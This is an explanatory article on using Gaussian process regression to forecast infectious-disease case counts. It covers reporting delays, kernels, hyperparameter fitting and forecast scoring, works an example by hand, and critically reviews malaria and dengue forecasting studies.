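# Gaussian process regression for forecasting infectious-disease case counts

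## Case counts, forecasts and how Gaussian process regression works

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method that estimates an unknown curve from noisy observations and predicts how it continues. It developed in geostatistics, where Georges Matheron named it kriging after the South African mining engineer D. G. Krige, and later spread to machine learning. Epidemiologists use it to forecast case counts for dengue, influenza and other infections in the weeks ahead.

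In Gaussian process regression, the analyst specifies how strongly the case counts of two weeks should resemble each other, given how far apart the weeks are. The rules of probability then combine this assumption with the past counts to produce a distribution for each future week. Most forecasting models instead start with an equation for the epidemic and adjust a few of its numbers to fit the data. Because Gaussian process regression does not use such an equation to fix the shape of the curve, it might follow a steep epidemic peak that a more rigid model would smooth away. Whether it does depends on how the calculation weighs past weeks and on the quality of the counts.

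### Incidence series and why the numbers change

An incidence count is the number of new cases that a surveillance system reports for one period, usually a week or a month. Forecasts use an incidence series, which lists these counts in time order. Many series have a yearly cycle of 12 monthly or 52 weekly observations. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020) point out in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* that counts are both larger and more variable near the seasonal peak than in the quiet months, so the weeks that matter most to a hospital are also the hardest to forecast.

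A published count is rarely final. For dengue, three to ten days pass between the mosquito bite and the first symptoms. The patient then has to seek care, a laboratory may have to confirm the infection, and local, regional and national offices have to forward the record. *Nowcast-It* (2025), a toolbox for correcting such delays, puts them at several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. Case counts usually rise as late reports arrive, which epidemiologists call backfill. But percentages can change in either direction. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (2025) notes that this happens with the share of insurance claims that concern COVID-19, because the numerator and the denominator are updated at different speeds.

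Few surveillance systems keep old versions of their case counts, so reporting delays are hard to measure. For *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026) repeatedly downloaded the Pan American Health Organization's dengue database, which covers 46 countries and territories, and compared the versions. They found delays in 91.4% of countries. Counts took an average of 13.9 weeks to reach their final value, with an interquartile range of 3 to 17 weeks. Most early counts were too low, but a few countries reported too many cases at first, possibly because laboratory tests later failed to confirm some suspected cases. Delays grew around Christmas and New Year, and they grew more with an outbreak's severity than with its size. Forecasters need to account for delays this long, although these patterns may shift because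 the study covers only two seasons.

In a hypothetical example from the same study, a country reports 90 dengue cases for week 20 after a one-week delay, 95 after five weeks and 100 after ten, and 100 is the final count. The one-week report is 90% complete, so multiplying it by about 1.1 gives the final count. In real time, the analyst doesn't know the final count and has to estimate the multiplier from earlier weeks.

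Counts for the latest weeks are the least complete because reports are still arriving, so an epidemic that is still growing can look as if it has started to decline. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (2026) describes the standard layout for this problem, the reporting triangle. Each row is a week in which cases occurred, each column is a delay, and the bottom right corner is empty because those reports have not come in yet. Adding up only the filled cells biases recent counts downwards.

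Researchers who test a method on old data often use the final figures, because those are what the database kept. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (2026) warns that this practice yields a best case that no health department will see in real time. The warning applies to one of the main tests of Gaussian processes on case counts. In *Phenomenological forecasting of disease incidence using heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2017), Johnson, Gramacy and colleagues used weekly dengue counts from San Juan, Puerto Rico, and Iquitos, Peru, which the organisers of a forecasting competition had supplied in final form.

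### Forecasts and nowcasts

Lauer and colleagues define a forecast as a quantitative statement about something that nobody has yet observed, conditional on the data so far. The event may already have happened. If the data stop at 1 April, an estimate made on 1 May for 15 April is still a forecast. Such an estimate is usually called a nowcast, which *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey of the field, describes as predicting the present. A forecast's horizon is the time between the last available observation and the date being forecast.

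In practice the two tasks overlap. Thailand's health ministry received 75% of its reports of dengue haemorrhagic fever within ten weeks of infection, so a Thai forecasting project that Lauer and colleagues describe discarded the latest twelve weeks of data. Its model then had to predict those twelve weeks as well as the future. Other forecasters keep the incomplete counts and scale them up with a model of past reporting delays. Discarding recent data is simple and stable, but it lengthens the forecast horizon, and accuracy falls quickly as the horizon grows.

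A point forecast is a single number, such as 25 cases in week 14. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every possible number, and even the most likely number may have a probability of only 10%. A point forecast can be badly misleading. For example, if a season will probably be either very mild or very severe, the mean of the distribution corresponds to a moderate season, which is unlikely.

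Health officials often care more about the whole season than about any one week. The usual seasonal targets are the peak week (the week with the highest incidence), the peak size (the incidence in that week) and the season total.

### Parametric models and what "non-parametric" means

The main alternatives to Gaussian process forecasts are three older kinds of model. A seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average (SARIMA) model predicts the next count as a linear combination of recent counts, counts from the same time in earlier seasons and its own recent errors. Negative binomial regression predicts the count from inputs such as temperature, rainfall and earlier incidence, and describes the scatter with a whole-number distribution whose variance can exceed its mean. The SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick proposed, divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered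 people and calculates how they move from one group to the next. In its simplest version, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

These are parametric models, which means the analyst fixes the equation and its number of parameters in advance. Ten more years of data will make the parameter estimates more precise but will not add parameters. If the equation cannot produce the shape of the true epidemic curve, more data will not make the model fit it.

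A non-parametric model does not fix the curve's form in advance, and its complexity can grow with the data. It still makes assumptions and has numbers to set. In a Gaussian process, these numbers are called hyperparameters, the adjustable settings of its covariance function and its noise. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, explain why the method is still called non-parametric. It is always equivalent to a linear model with weights on a set of basis functions, and for the most common covariance function that set is infinite. The calculation averages over every possible value of the weights, so the final formulas contain only the few settings that govern the weights as a group, not the weights themselves.

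The predicted curve is a sum of bumps, one centred on each observation, so it grows more complex as data are added. Ten years of weekly data give a curve made of 520 bumps.

SIR is the only mechanistic model among these. It is built on how infection spreads, so it can produce an epidemic unlike any on record. SARIMA, negative binomial regression and a Gaussian process on case counts are statistical models, which assume that future incidence will follow patterns in past incidence. A Gaussian process makes this assumption even though it does not impose a fixed shape on the curve.

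### From prior to forecast

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. For an incidence series, the simplest input is the week number, and the function is the underlying epidemic curve. "Jointly normal" means that each week's value follows a bell curve and that covariances alone describe how different weeks' values vary together.

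Two ingredients specify a GP completely. One is the mean function, the value that the analyst expects in each week before seeing any data. It is common to subtract the average from the data and set this function to zero. The other is the kernel, also called the covariance function, which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The squared exponential kernel is the usual starting point:

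$$k(t,t') = v\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here *t* and *t′* are two weeks, *v* is the variance of the curve around its mean, and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how far apart two weeks can be before their values stop being related. Other kernels encode other assumptions, such as a yearly cycle.

The kernel and the mean function together define the prior, which is the distribution over epidemic curves before any case counts are observed. Curves drawn at random from the prior change more gradually over time when the kernel's length-scale is longer.

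Observed counts scatter around the underlying curve, so the model adds a noise variance σ², which the spatial literature calls the nugget. Each observation is then the curve's value plus an independent normal error. Write *y* for the list of past observations, *K* for the table of kernel values between every pair of past weeks, *c* for the list of kernel values between the target week and each past week, and *f* for the curve's unknown value in the target week *t*. Under the prior, past and future together follow a single normal distribution:

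$$\begin{pmatrix} y \\ f \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \begin{pmatrix} K+\sigma^2 I & c \\ c^{\top} & k(t,t) \end{pmatrix}\right)$$

The symbol *I* stands for the identity matrix, which adds the noise to each observation's own variance and leaves the covariances between weeks alone.

Forecasting now means asking what this joint distribution implies for *f* once *y* is known. Rasmussen and Williams offer a picture: draw a great many curves from the prior, throw away those that disagree with the observations, and look at where the survivors go. Nobody has to do this literally, because the normal distribution gives the answer in closed form. The forecast for *f* is itself normal, with mean μ and variance *s*²:

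$$\mu = c^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$$

$$s^2 = k(t,t) - c^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}c$$

The variance of a forecast for the reported figure is the variance of the smooth curve beneath it plus σ². Johnson and colleagues apply the same formulas to dengue, with a kernel that compares weeks on several features besides their place in the calendar.

The forecast mean is a weighted sum of past observations, with weights that depend on the timing of the observations and on the hyperparameters, but not on the counts. The forecast variance is the prior variance minus a term for the information gained from the observations, and it does not depend on the counts either. With the hyperparameters held constant, a week when cases surge therefore narrows the forecast exactly as much as a quiet week, and no new observation can widen it. This suits epidemics poorly because their counts vary more when they are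 high, and much of the work on fitting GPs to disease data is meant to correct the problem.

### Two weeks of data, worked by hand

This example uses a squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and a length-scale of 2 weeks, and a noise variance of 0.1. The data are the logarithms of two weekly case counts, minus the series average: 0.5 in week 1 and 1.0 in week 2. If the average corresponds to 20 cases, the count rose from about 33 to about 54.

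For weeks one apart the kernel gives exp(−1/8) = 0.882, and for weeks two apart exp(−4/8) = 0.607. Each observation has a covariance with itself of 1 plus the noise, so

$$K+\sigma^2 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.882 \\ 0.882 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.55 & -2.05 \\ -2.05 & 2.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the inverse by the data (0.5, 1.0) gives −0.77 and 1.53. Week 3 is two weeks from week 1 and one week from week 2, so *c* is (0.607, 0.882). The predicted mean is 0.607 × (−0.77) + 0.882 × 1.53, or about 0.88. The calculation for later weeks differs only in *c*.

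| Target week | Weight on week 1 | Weight on week 2 | Predicted mean | Standard deviation of the curve | Median in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.26 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 48 |
| 4 | −0.41 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 39 |
| 5 | −0.32 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 30 |
| 6 | −0.16 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 24 |

The weight on week 1 is negative because, for a given value in week 2, a lower value in week 1 is evidence of a steeper rise and so raises the forecast. The forecast for week 3 is still below the last observation because part of the jump to 1.0 may have been noise and the prior pulls every estimate towards zero. If the noise variance is zero, the weights for week 3 become −0.78 and 1.57 and the prediction rises to about 1.18, or 65 cases. A straight line through the two points would reach 1.5. How far the forecast extends a surge therefore depends heavily on the noise variance hyperparameter.

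By week 6 the mean has fallen to 0.17 and the standard deviation has nearly returned to its prior value of 1. By week 10 the mean is practically zero. The forecast returns to the average because of the kernel. As the horizon grows, the covariances in *c* shrink toward zero and so do the weights, which leaves the data with almost no influence on the forecast. The decline in the forecast curve after week 3 therefore doesn't reflect immunity, vaccination or the weather.

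An analyst can use a seasonal average as the mean function. The GP then models departures from a typical year, and distant forecasts return to the seasonal average instead of a flat line. Inputs that link the current season to earlier ones have a similar effect, because the model can then use last year's peak to predict this year's.

With noise included, the 95% interval for week 3 in the example runs from about 15 to 158 cases, and two observations cannot support a much narrower one.

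An incomplete count for the latest week lowers the forecast. Suppose, in the same example, that only half of week 2's cases have arrived when the forecaster runs the model. The log value drops from 1.0 to 0.31, the prediction for week 3 drops from 0.88 to 0.18, and the forecast halves from 48 cases to 24. The latest week has a weight of almost exactly 1, so an error in its count changes the forecast by nearly the same proportion.

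### Choosing the hyperparameters

The example took its hyperparameters as given. In practice the analyst usually picks the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data with the unknown curve averaged out. For *n* observations its logarithm is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left|K+\sigma^2 I\right| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

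Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets the expression as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The first term measures how well the model fits the data. The second penalises complexity, meaning the range of curves the settings allow. The third is a constant. A very short length-scale lets the curve pass almost exactly through every point, but the complexity penalty outweighs the gain in fit, so the criterion guards against overfitting without a separate correction. Slides from a Columbia University statistics course show that as the length-scale grows, the fit gets worse and the penalty gets smaller.

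Applied to the two-week example, with the other settings unchanged, the formula gives these values:

| Length-scale | Fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 weeks | −0.52 | −0.09 | −2.45 |
| 2 weeks | −0.57 | 0.42 | −1.99 |
| 10 weeks | −0.86 | 0.76 | −1.94 |

The half-week setting fits the data best but scores worst overall. The 2-week and 10-week settings score almost the same, although they imply very different forecasts. Two data points are too few to choose between them, and a short surveillance series may be little better.

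Rasmussen and Williams showed how a wrong length-scale can distort the noise estimate. They generated data from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and fitted the remaining settings. With a length-scale of 0.3, the estimated noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, and the curve swung sharply between neighbouring points of different heights. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and the curve drifted slowly with the data scattered widely around it. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative.

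In an epidemic, a sudden high count may be a peak or a reporting artifact. A GP has only the case series to distinguish the two. Because it is fitted to the whole series, a long run of quiet weeks can lead it to treat sharp changes as noise.

### From weekly forecasts to peak week, peak size and season total

The formulas above give a distribution for each week, but a seasonal target, such as the peak, depends on many weeks at once. Reading the peak off the predicted mean curve usually underestimates the expected peak height and never overestimates it. Each possible epidemic has its own highest week, and averaging many epidemics that peak in different weeks produces a curve flatter than most of them.

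Johnson and colleagues solve this by simulation. For a set of future weeks, the predictive formulas give a list of means and a table of covariances, which define a joint normal distribution. A computer draws a complete trajectory from that distribution, with one value for every remaining week of the season, and converts it back to case counts. It then records the peak week, the number of cases in that week and the total across all weeks. After many draws, the share of trajectories that peak in week 30 is the forecast probability that the season peaks in week 30. Probabilities for the peak height and the total are calculated the same way. In the dengue study, it took millions of draws to produce smooth distributions for all three targets.

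Drawing the weeks jointly preserves the correlation between them. In the worked example, the uncertain values of weeks 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.89, because a curve that runs high in one almost certainly runs high in the other. The underlying curve is higher in week 3 than in week 4 in about 70% of joint draws. Drawing the two weeks separately would cut that to 59% and make the timing of the peak look less certain than it is. But separate draws would make the season total look more certain than it is, because high and low weeks would cancel.

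The median of the draws is a suitable single-number forecast when the target has one likely value. For a season with two possible humps, the median peak week may fall in the trough between them, so Johnson and colleagues suggest reporting the week that has the highest count in the most draws.

Reported counts are noisy, so the highest reported count may not mark the true peak. A GP can represent this uncertainty by simulating past weeks as well as future ones. The dengue competition scored entries against the reported counts, so the team replaced the simulated past values with the observed ones, though they considered this wrong for real public health use.

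### Scoring a forecast

A forecast's score is meaningful only if the test data played no part in building the model. Lauer and colleagues show why in their forecasts of yearly dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces. They compared 202 model specifications on data from 2000 to 2009 and kept 2010 to 2014 for testing. The model that fitted the earlier years most closely used 14 inputs. Cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out one year and predicts it from the others, selected a model with 5. On the test years, a model with a single input beat the one with 5.

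The two standard measures of error for point forecasts are mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE). MAE is the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives more weight to large errors, such as a missed peak. If three weekly forecasts miss by 2 cases and a fourth, at the peak, misses by 10, the MAE is 4 and the RMSE is 5.3. The best point forecast also depends on the measure, because the mean of the forecast distribution minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. The mean and median are equal for a normal distribution, but they differ once a forecast that is normal on the log scale is converted to cases.

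Neither measure says whether a forecast was honest about its uncertainty. The log score does. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. A forecast that gave 10% to the outcome scores −2.3, and one that gave 20% scores −1.6. When the forecast is a normal density with mean μ and total variance *s*² + σ², as for a GP, the log score of an outcome *z* is

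$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\big(2\pi(s^2+\sigma^2)\big) - \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2(s^2+\sigma^2)}$$

A narrow forecast gains from the first term but risks a heavy loss from the second. The log score is proper, which means that a forecaster can do no better on average than to report what the model implies. Its weakness is that it can be too severe, because an outcome with zero forecast probability scores minus infinity, and one such week makes the average minus infinity as well.

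The log score also needs a full distribution, and many forecasters publish only intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the alternative for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project that collected forecasts from many teams. It starts from the score of a single interval. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

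$$IS_{\alpha} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-z,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(z-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose 70 cases occur. A 90% interval from 20 to 60 has a width of 40 and misses the outcome by 10 cases. With α = 0.1, each case it misses by adds 20 points, so the score is 240. A 90% interval from 10 to 80 contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 70.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines *K* such intervals with the absolute error of the median *m*:

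$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac{1}{2}}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,|z-m| + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_i}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_i}\right)$$

The Hub used 11 intervals, with nominal levels from 10% to 98%. WIS penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the observed count. It is measured in cases, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, calls WIS the de facto standard in the field.

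WIS and the log score can rank the same forecasts differently, and they tend to do so when case counts far exceed the forecasts. Bracher and colleagues compare two negative binomial forecasts for a case where the observed count is 190. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, while forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. F gets the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread puts slightly more probability on a count that high. G gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its intervals are closer to the outcome. G was more useful for a hospital planning beds, because its pessimistic scenario, the 95% quantile, was 128 cases, against 118 under F. A claim that one method handles peaks better than another can therefore depend on the choice of score.

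WIS also grows with the size of the counts, so large places and severe weeks dominate a simple average. To correct for this in its yearly influenza forecasting challenge, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes logarithms before scoring, then divides each model's WIS by that of a baseline that carries the latest value forward. A result below 1, called the relative WIS, means the model did better than the baseline. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the baseline did better than 9 of the 28 models that qualified for the analysis.

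Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's stated interval, is the simplest check on stated uncertainty. For a 95% interval, it should be close to 95%. Coverage alone cannot rank forecasts, because a wide enough interval will always contain the outcome, and good average coverage can hide poor coverage when forecasts matter most. In the 2023–24 influenza season, CDC found only nine models whose 95% intervals contained more than 90% of outcomes, including its own ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts. Coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, the week hospital admissions peaked.

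## Kernels: what they assume about an epidemic and how far the fitted values can be interpreted

The kernel largely determines how a Gaussian process continues an epidemic curve beyond the last observation. According to Duvenaud's online guide, *The Kernel Cookbook*, two widely used software packages deliberately offer no default kernel because the person who knows the data is best placed to choose one. For case counts, the choice controls how fast modelled incidence can change, whether it repeats every year and how closely one season resembles the next. Some forecasters also interpret the fitted kernel as evidence about the disease.

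### Five basic kernels

Most kernels in epidemic models are combinations of five simple ones. In the formulas below, *r* is the number of weeks between *t* and *t′*, *v* is a variance and ℓ is a length-scale.

| Kernel | Formula | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | $v\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$ | Smooth, rounded waves |
| Matérn 5/2 | $v\left(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}+\frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt5\,r}{\ell}\right)$ | Waves with somewhat sharper turns |
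| Rational quadratic | $v\left(1+\frac{r^2}{2\alpha\ell^2}\right)^{-\alpha}$ | Quick ripples on top of slow waves |
| Periodic | $v\exp\left(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi r/p)}{\ell^2}\right)$ | The same shape every *p* weeks |
| Linear | $v_b+v_s(t-c)(t'-c)$ | A straight line |

The squared exponential kernel produces very smooth curves, with derivatives of every order. If its length-scale is ℓ weeks, the curve rises through its mean once every 2πℓ weeks on average (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*). With a length-scale of 2 weeks, the curve rises through its mean once every 12.6 weeks on average, and past a threshold two standard deviations above the mean about once every 93 weeks.

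This much smoothness is a problem when an outbreak starts suddenly. The abrupt rise favours a short length-scale, but the kernel has only one length-scale for the whole series. Duvenaud warns that the smallest wiggle in the data usually sets it, and that the model then extrapolates badly even where the curve is smooth. A fitted length-scale that keeps shrinking as data arrive is a sign of this problem.

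The Matérn family has an extra parameter for smoothness. When it is 5/2, the curve has a slope and a curvature at every point, but the curvature can change abruptly. Rasmussen and Williams report the statistician Michael Stein's view that the squared exponential is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes and that Matérn kernels are the better choice. They also note that, in one dimension, the Matérn 5/2 kernel corresponds to a particular third-order autoregression in continuous time, and the rougher Matérn 1/2 kernel to a first-order one. A GP with a Matérn kernel is therefore more closely related to autoregressive forecasting than the label "non-parametric" suggests.

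The rational quadratic kernel is a mixture of squared exponentials with different length-scales. The parameter α controls how widely the length-scales vary, and as it grows the kernel approaches a single squared exponential. A small α suits a series that combines short outbreaks with changes over years. The table below gives the correlation between one week and another under each kernel when the length-scale is 2 weeks.

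| Kernel | 1 week apart | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Rational quadratic, α = 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Under the Matérn kernel, this week's count is strongly correlated with next week's but only weakly with the count a month from now. Duvenaud's rule of thumb is that a squared exponential kernel generally can't extrapolate more than one length-scale beyond the data. Forecasting months ahead requires a kernel under which counts months apart are still correlated.

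The periodic kernel does this by changing how it measures distance. Saad and Walker (2026) derive it in *Probabilistic Seasonality*, a paper on economic statistics, by wrapping the time axis around a circle of radius 1. One full turn takes *p* weeks, so week *t* sits at the angle 2π*t*/*p*, and the straight-line distance between points *r* weeks apart is 2|sin(π*r*/*p*)|. Replacing *r* with this distance in the squared exponential formula gives the periodic kernel. Weeks exactly *p* apart land on the same point and have a correlation of 1, so the curve repeats exactly and indefinitely.

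A periodic kernel maps time onto a circle, and its length-scale is a distance on that circle rather than a number of weeks. With a period of 52 weeks and a length-scale of 1, the correlation is 0.37 between weeks a quarter of a year apart and 0.14 between weeks half a year apart. The correlation is never negative, so this kernel cannot represent a pattern in which a severe rainy season makes a quiet dry season more likely.

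The linear kernel is the only one of the five that depends on the dates themselves and not just on the gap between them. *c* is a reference date, and *v*<sub>b</sub> and *v*<sub>s</sub> are the prior variances of the line's height at that date and of its slope. A GP with this kernel alone is Bayesian linear regression. A straight line through log case counts means exponential growth or decline, which soon gives unrealistic forecasts. Disease models more often apply the linear kernel to inputs such as temperature than to time.

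### Adding and multiplying kernels

Rasmussen and Williams prove that the sum and product of two kernels are also valid kernels. If two random curves are independent, the covariance of their sum is the sum of their covariances. If they also have mean zero, the covariance of their product is the product of their covariances. The product of two GPs is not itself a GP, but there is a GP with the same covariance, and the model uses that one.

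*Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) likens the sum of two kernels to a logical OR and their product to a logical AND. Two weeks are similar under the sum if either kernel gives them a high value, and under the product only if both do.

For a seasonal disease, adding a Matérn kernel to a periodic one describes a fixed seasonal curve with temporary departures from it. A severe year is one such departure, and the forecast then returns to the same average season, however far ahead it goes. Multiplying the kernels instead describes a seasonal curve that changes shape over time, so two weeks resemble each other only if they fall at the same point in the season and are not too many years apart.

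Multiplying a periodic kernel with a period of 52 weeks and a length-scale of 1 by a Matérn 5/2 kernel with a length-scale of 58 weeks gives a correlation of 0.59 between a given week and the same week one year earlier. The correlation falls to 0.19 after two years and 0.05 after three. Weeks half a year apart have a correlation of 0.12. The forecast for next March therefore relies on last March, gives much less weight to the March before and almost none to anything older. Forecasters call this drifting seasonal pattern quasi-periodic, and it suits diseases whose peaks vary in timing and size. However, a forecast many years ahead returns to the flat average instead of a typical season.

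Multiplying a linear kernel by a periodic one gives seasonal swings that grow steadily, a pattern Duvenaud and colleagues found in monthly airline passenger numbers. Models of real epidemics tend to have several parts. A Brazilian dengue model has three, one for Singapore has four, and a Ghanaian malaria model has five.

A sum has a practical advantage, because the analyst can split the forecast into its parts. If the kernel is *k*₁ + *k*₂, the contribution of the first part is

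$$\mu_1 = c_1^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$$

where *c*₁ holds the covariances between the target week and past weeks under *k*₁ alone. The contributions add up exactly to the full forecast. For a kernel with a trend and a seasonal part, an analyst can plot each one separately and see which of them produces a predicted rise.

Duvenaud and colleagues also automated the choice of kernel. Their program starts with the basic kernels, keeps the one with the best score, tries every way of adding or multiplying another kernel, and repeats. The score is the marginal likelihood at the best hyperparameters, minus a penalty for their number. They tested the program on 300 data points generated from known kernels, with added noise. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the program found all the important structure in all but one case. When signal and noise were equally strong, it chose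 a squared exponential times a periodic kernel for a data set whose true kernel had no periodic part. So when case counts are noisy, a periodic term in the best-scoring kernel is weak evidence that the disease is seasonal.

### Structure in the mean: malaria admissions in Ghana

When the season sits in the mean function *m*(*t*) instead, the forecast becomes

$$\mu = m(t) + c^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-m)$$

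where *m* inside the brackets stands for the mean function's values in the past weeks.

Unlike a seasonal kernel, a mean function is a fixed curve, and the forecast variance contains no term for errors in it. If the analyst estimates the seasonal average from three years of data, the intervals are calculated as if that average were exact. A seasonal kernel treats the shape of the season as unknown, so a short series produces wider intervals. A compromise is to give the height and slope of the mean their own normal priors and average over them, which amounts to moving them into the kernel. Duvenaud notes that this calculation is exact for constant and linear means.

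Much depends on where a model represents seasonality, as a recent malaria study shows. *Hybrid Probabilistic Forecasting of Under-Five Malaria Admissions in Ghana* (Ansah-Narh, Asare Afrane and Bremang Tandoh, 2026) combined a GP with Holt-Winters smoothing, a classical method that updates its estimates of a series' level, trend and seasonal effects with each new observation. The study used 120 monthly totals of hospital admissions of young children from 2014 to 2023. The GP's kernel summed five parts: a squared exponential for smooth change within a season, a periodic kernel for the yearly cycle, a rational quadratic for medium-term change, a long-term kernel, and white noise for reporting errors. The optimiser could choose any period between 6 and 24 months.

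The paper describes two ways to combine Holt-Winters with a GP. In the first, the Holt-Winters curve is the mean function and the GP models the residuals. In the second, the GP produces a forecast and Holt-Winters then smooths the forecast mean. The reported results use the second design. Because the smoothing happens after the GP has made its forecast, the final curve and its intervals no longer come from a single probability model. The stated formula adds a positive amount to the GP's variance at every horizon, which should widen the intervals, yet the paper describes the hybrid's near-term intervals as narrower.

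Ansah-Narh and colleagues report an R² of 0.9906 for the hybrid, which measures how closely its errors follow a normal distribution. They give 0.8213 for Holt-Winters alone, 0.3882 for SARIMA and 0.3043 for a straight line. R² normally means the share of variation in the data that a model accounts for, but the paper's table of residual diagnostics lists 0.9906 as the R² of a Q–Q plot, which compares the sorted errors with those of a normal distribution. A model with large, normally distributed errors could score just as well, so the figure doesn't show whether the hybrid forecasts better.

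The study did include a suitable test, in which the team trained models on the data up to a given month, forecast the next 12 months and repeated this through 2019–2023. However, the paper reports scores and significance tests only for the straight line, Holt-Winters and SARIMA. Holt-Winters clearly beat the straight line (p < 0.001), and its lead over SARIMA was borderline (p = 0.056). Even these scores need care, because Holt-Winters has an RMSE of 0.1071 and an MAE of 7.081. An RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE of the same errors, so the two must be on different scales.

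The paper also cites 94.2% of residuals falling within two standard deviations as a sign of good calibration. These residuals come from the data the GP was fitted to, so they don't measure coverage for future months. The model projects 8,000 to 12,200 admissions a month for 2024–2028, and the team advises health districts to rely on the first 6 to 12 months. It is unknown whether the GP improves on Holt-Winters over those 6 to 12 months.

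### Dengue in 298 Brazilian cities

Albinati, Meira and Pappa (2016) ran a much larger test in *An Accurate Gaussian Process-Based Early Warning System for Dengue Fever*, forecasting weekly dengue incidence in all 298 Brazilian cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They argued that dengue is too complex for the fixed behaviour that parametric models impose, and that a GP would be more accurate while remaining interpretable.

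The data covered 209 weeks, from January 2011 to December 2014. The team converted confirmed cases to cases per 100,000 people and took logarithms. They added weekly temperature, rainfall and humidity from the nearest of 287 weather stations. Because weather affects mosquitoes first and people later, they shifted each weather series by between 4 and 26 weeks, choosing for each city the shift that gave the best correlation with dengue in the first two years. The model then forecast each week from the start of the third year, using all data up to four weeks before, a lead that would give health authorities time to act.

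The kernel has three parts:

$$k = v_1 M\!\left(\tfrac{r}{\ell_1}\right) \;+\; v_2 M\!\left(\tfrac{r}{\ell_2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi r/p)}{\ell_3^2}\right) \;+\; v_3+\sum_{j}\frac{x_j x'_j}{\lambda_j^2}$$

*M* is the Matérn 5/2 correlation, and the *x*<sub>j</sub> are the three weather inputs, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The first part links neighbouring weeks. The second is the quasi-periodic kernel, which models a season that drifts from year to year. The third is a linear kernel on the weather inputs, in which a larger λ means a weaker weather effect.

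The comparison included three other models. The first was a linear regression on weather alone. The second was a first-order autoregression, which predicts each week from the week before. It was fitted to the latest 12 weeks and applied repeatedly to forecast four weeks ahead. The third was a negative binomial model that an earlier researcher had designed for dengue in Brazil, with weather, the Pacific temperature cycle El Niño, population density, altitude and effects for neighbouring areas. That model was built for monthly data on groups of municipalities, so the team had to adapt it to weekly city data and fit it to clusters of up to ten cities at a time.

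The GP did better than each of the three in at least 78% of cities, a statistically significant difference. The median correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.64 overall, 0.70 in the Southeast and 0.76 in the Centre-West, where incidence was highest. The team also tested how well the forecasts separated low, medium and high incidence, with boundaries at 25 and 75 weekly cases per 100,000. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a week from a higher band receives a higher forecast than a week from a lower band. Among the 71% of cities that reached at least medium incidence, the GP's median AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

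These results show that the GP forecasts had skill, but not that non-parametric flexibility was the reason. The GP was the only model that used both recent cases and cases from the same weeks of the previous year. The autoregression's 12-week window was too short to cover a yearly cycle, and the weather regression used no past cases. A SARIMA model, or even the average of earlier years, would have been a harder test. The paper also reports that the GP's advantage in correlation over the autoregression came in low-incidence cities, and that the two performed similarly where incidence was medium or high.

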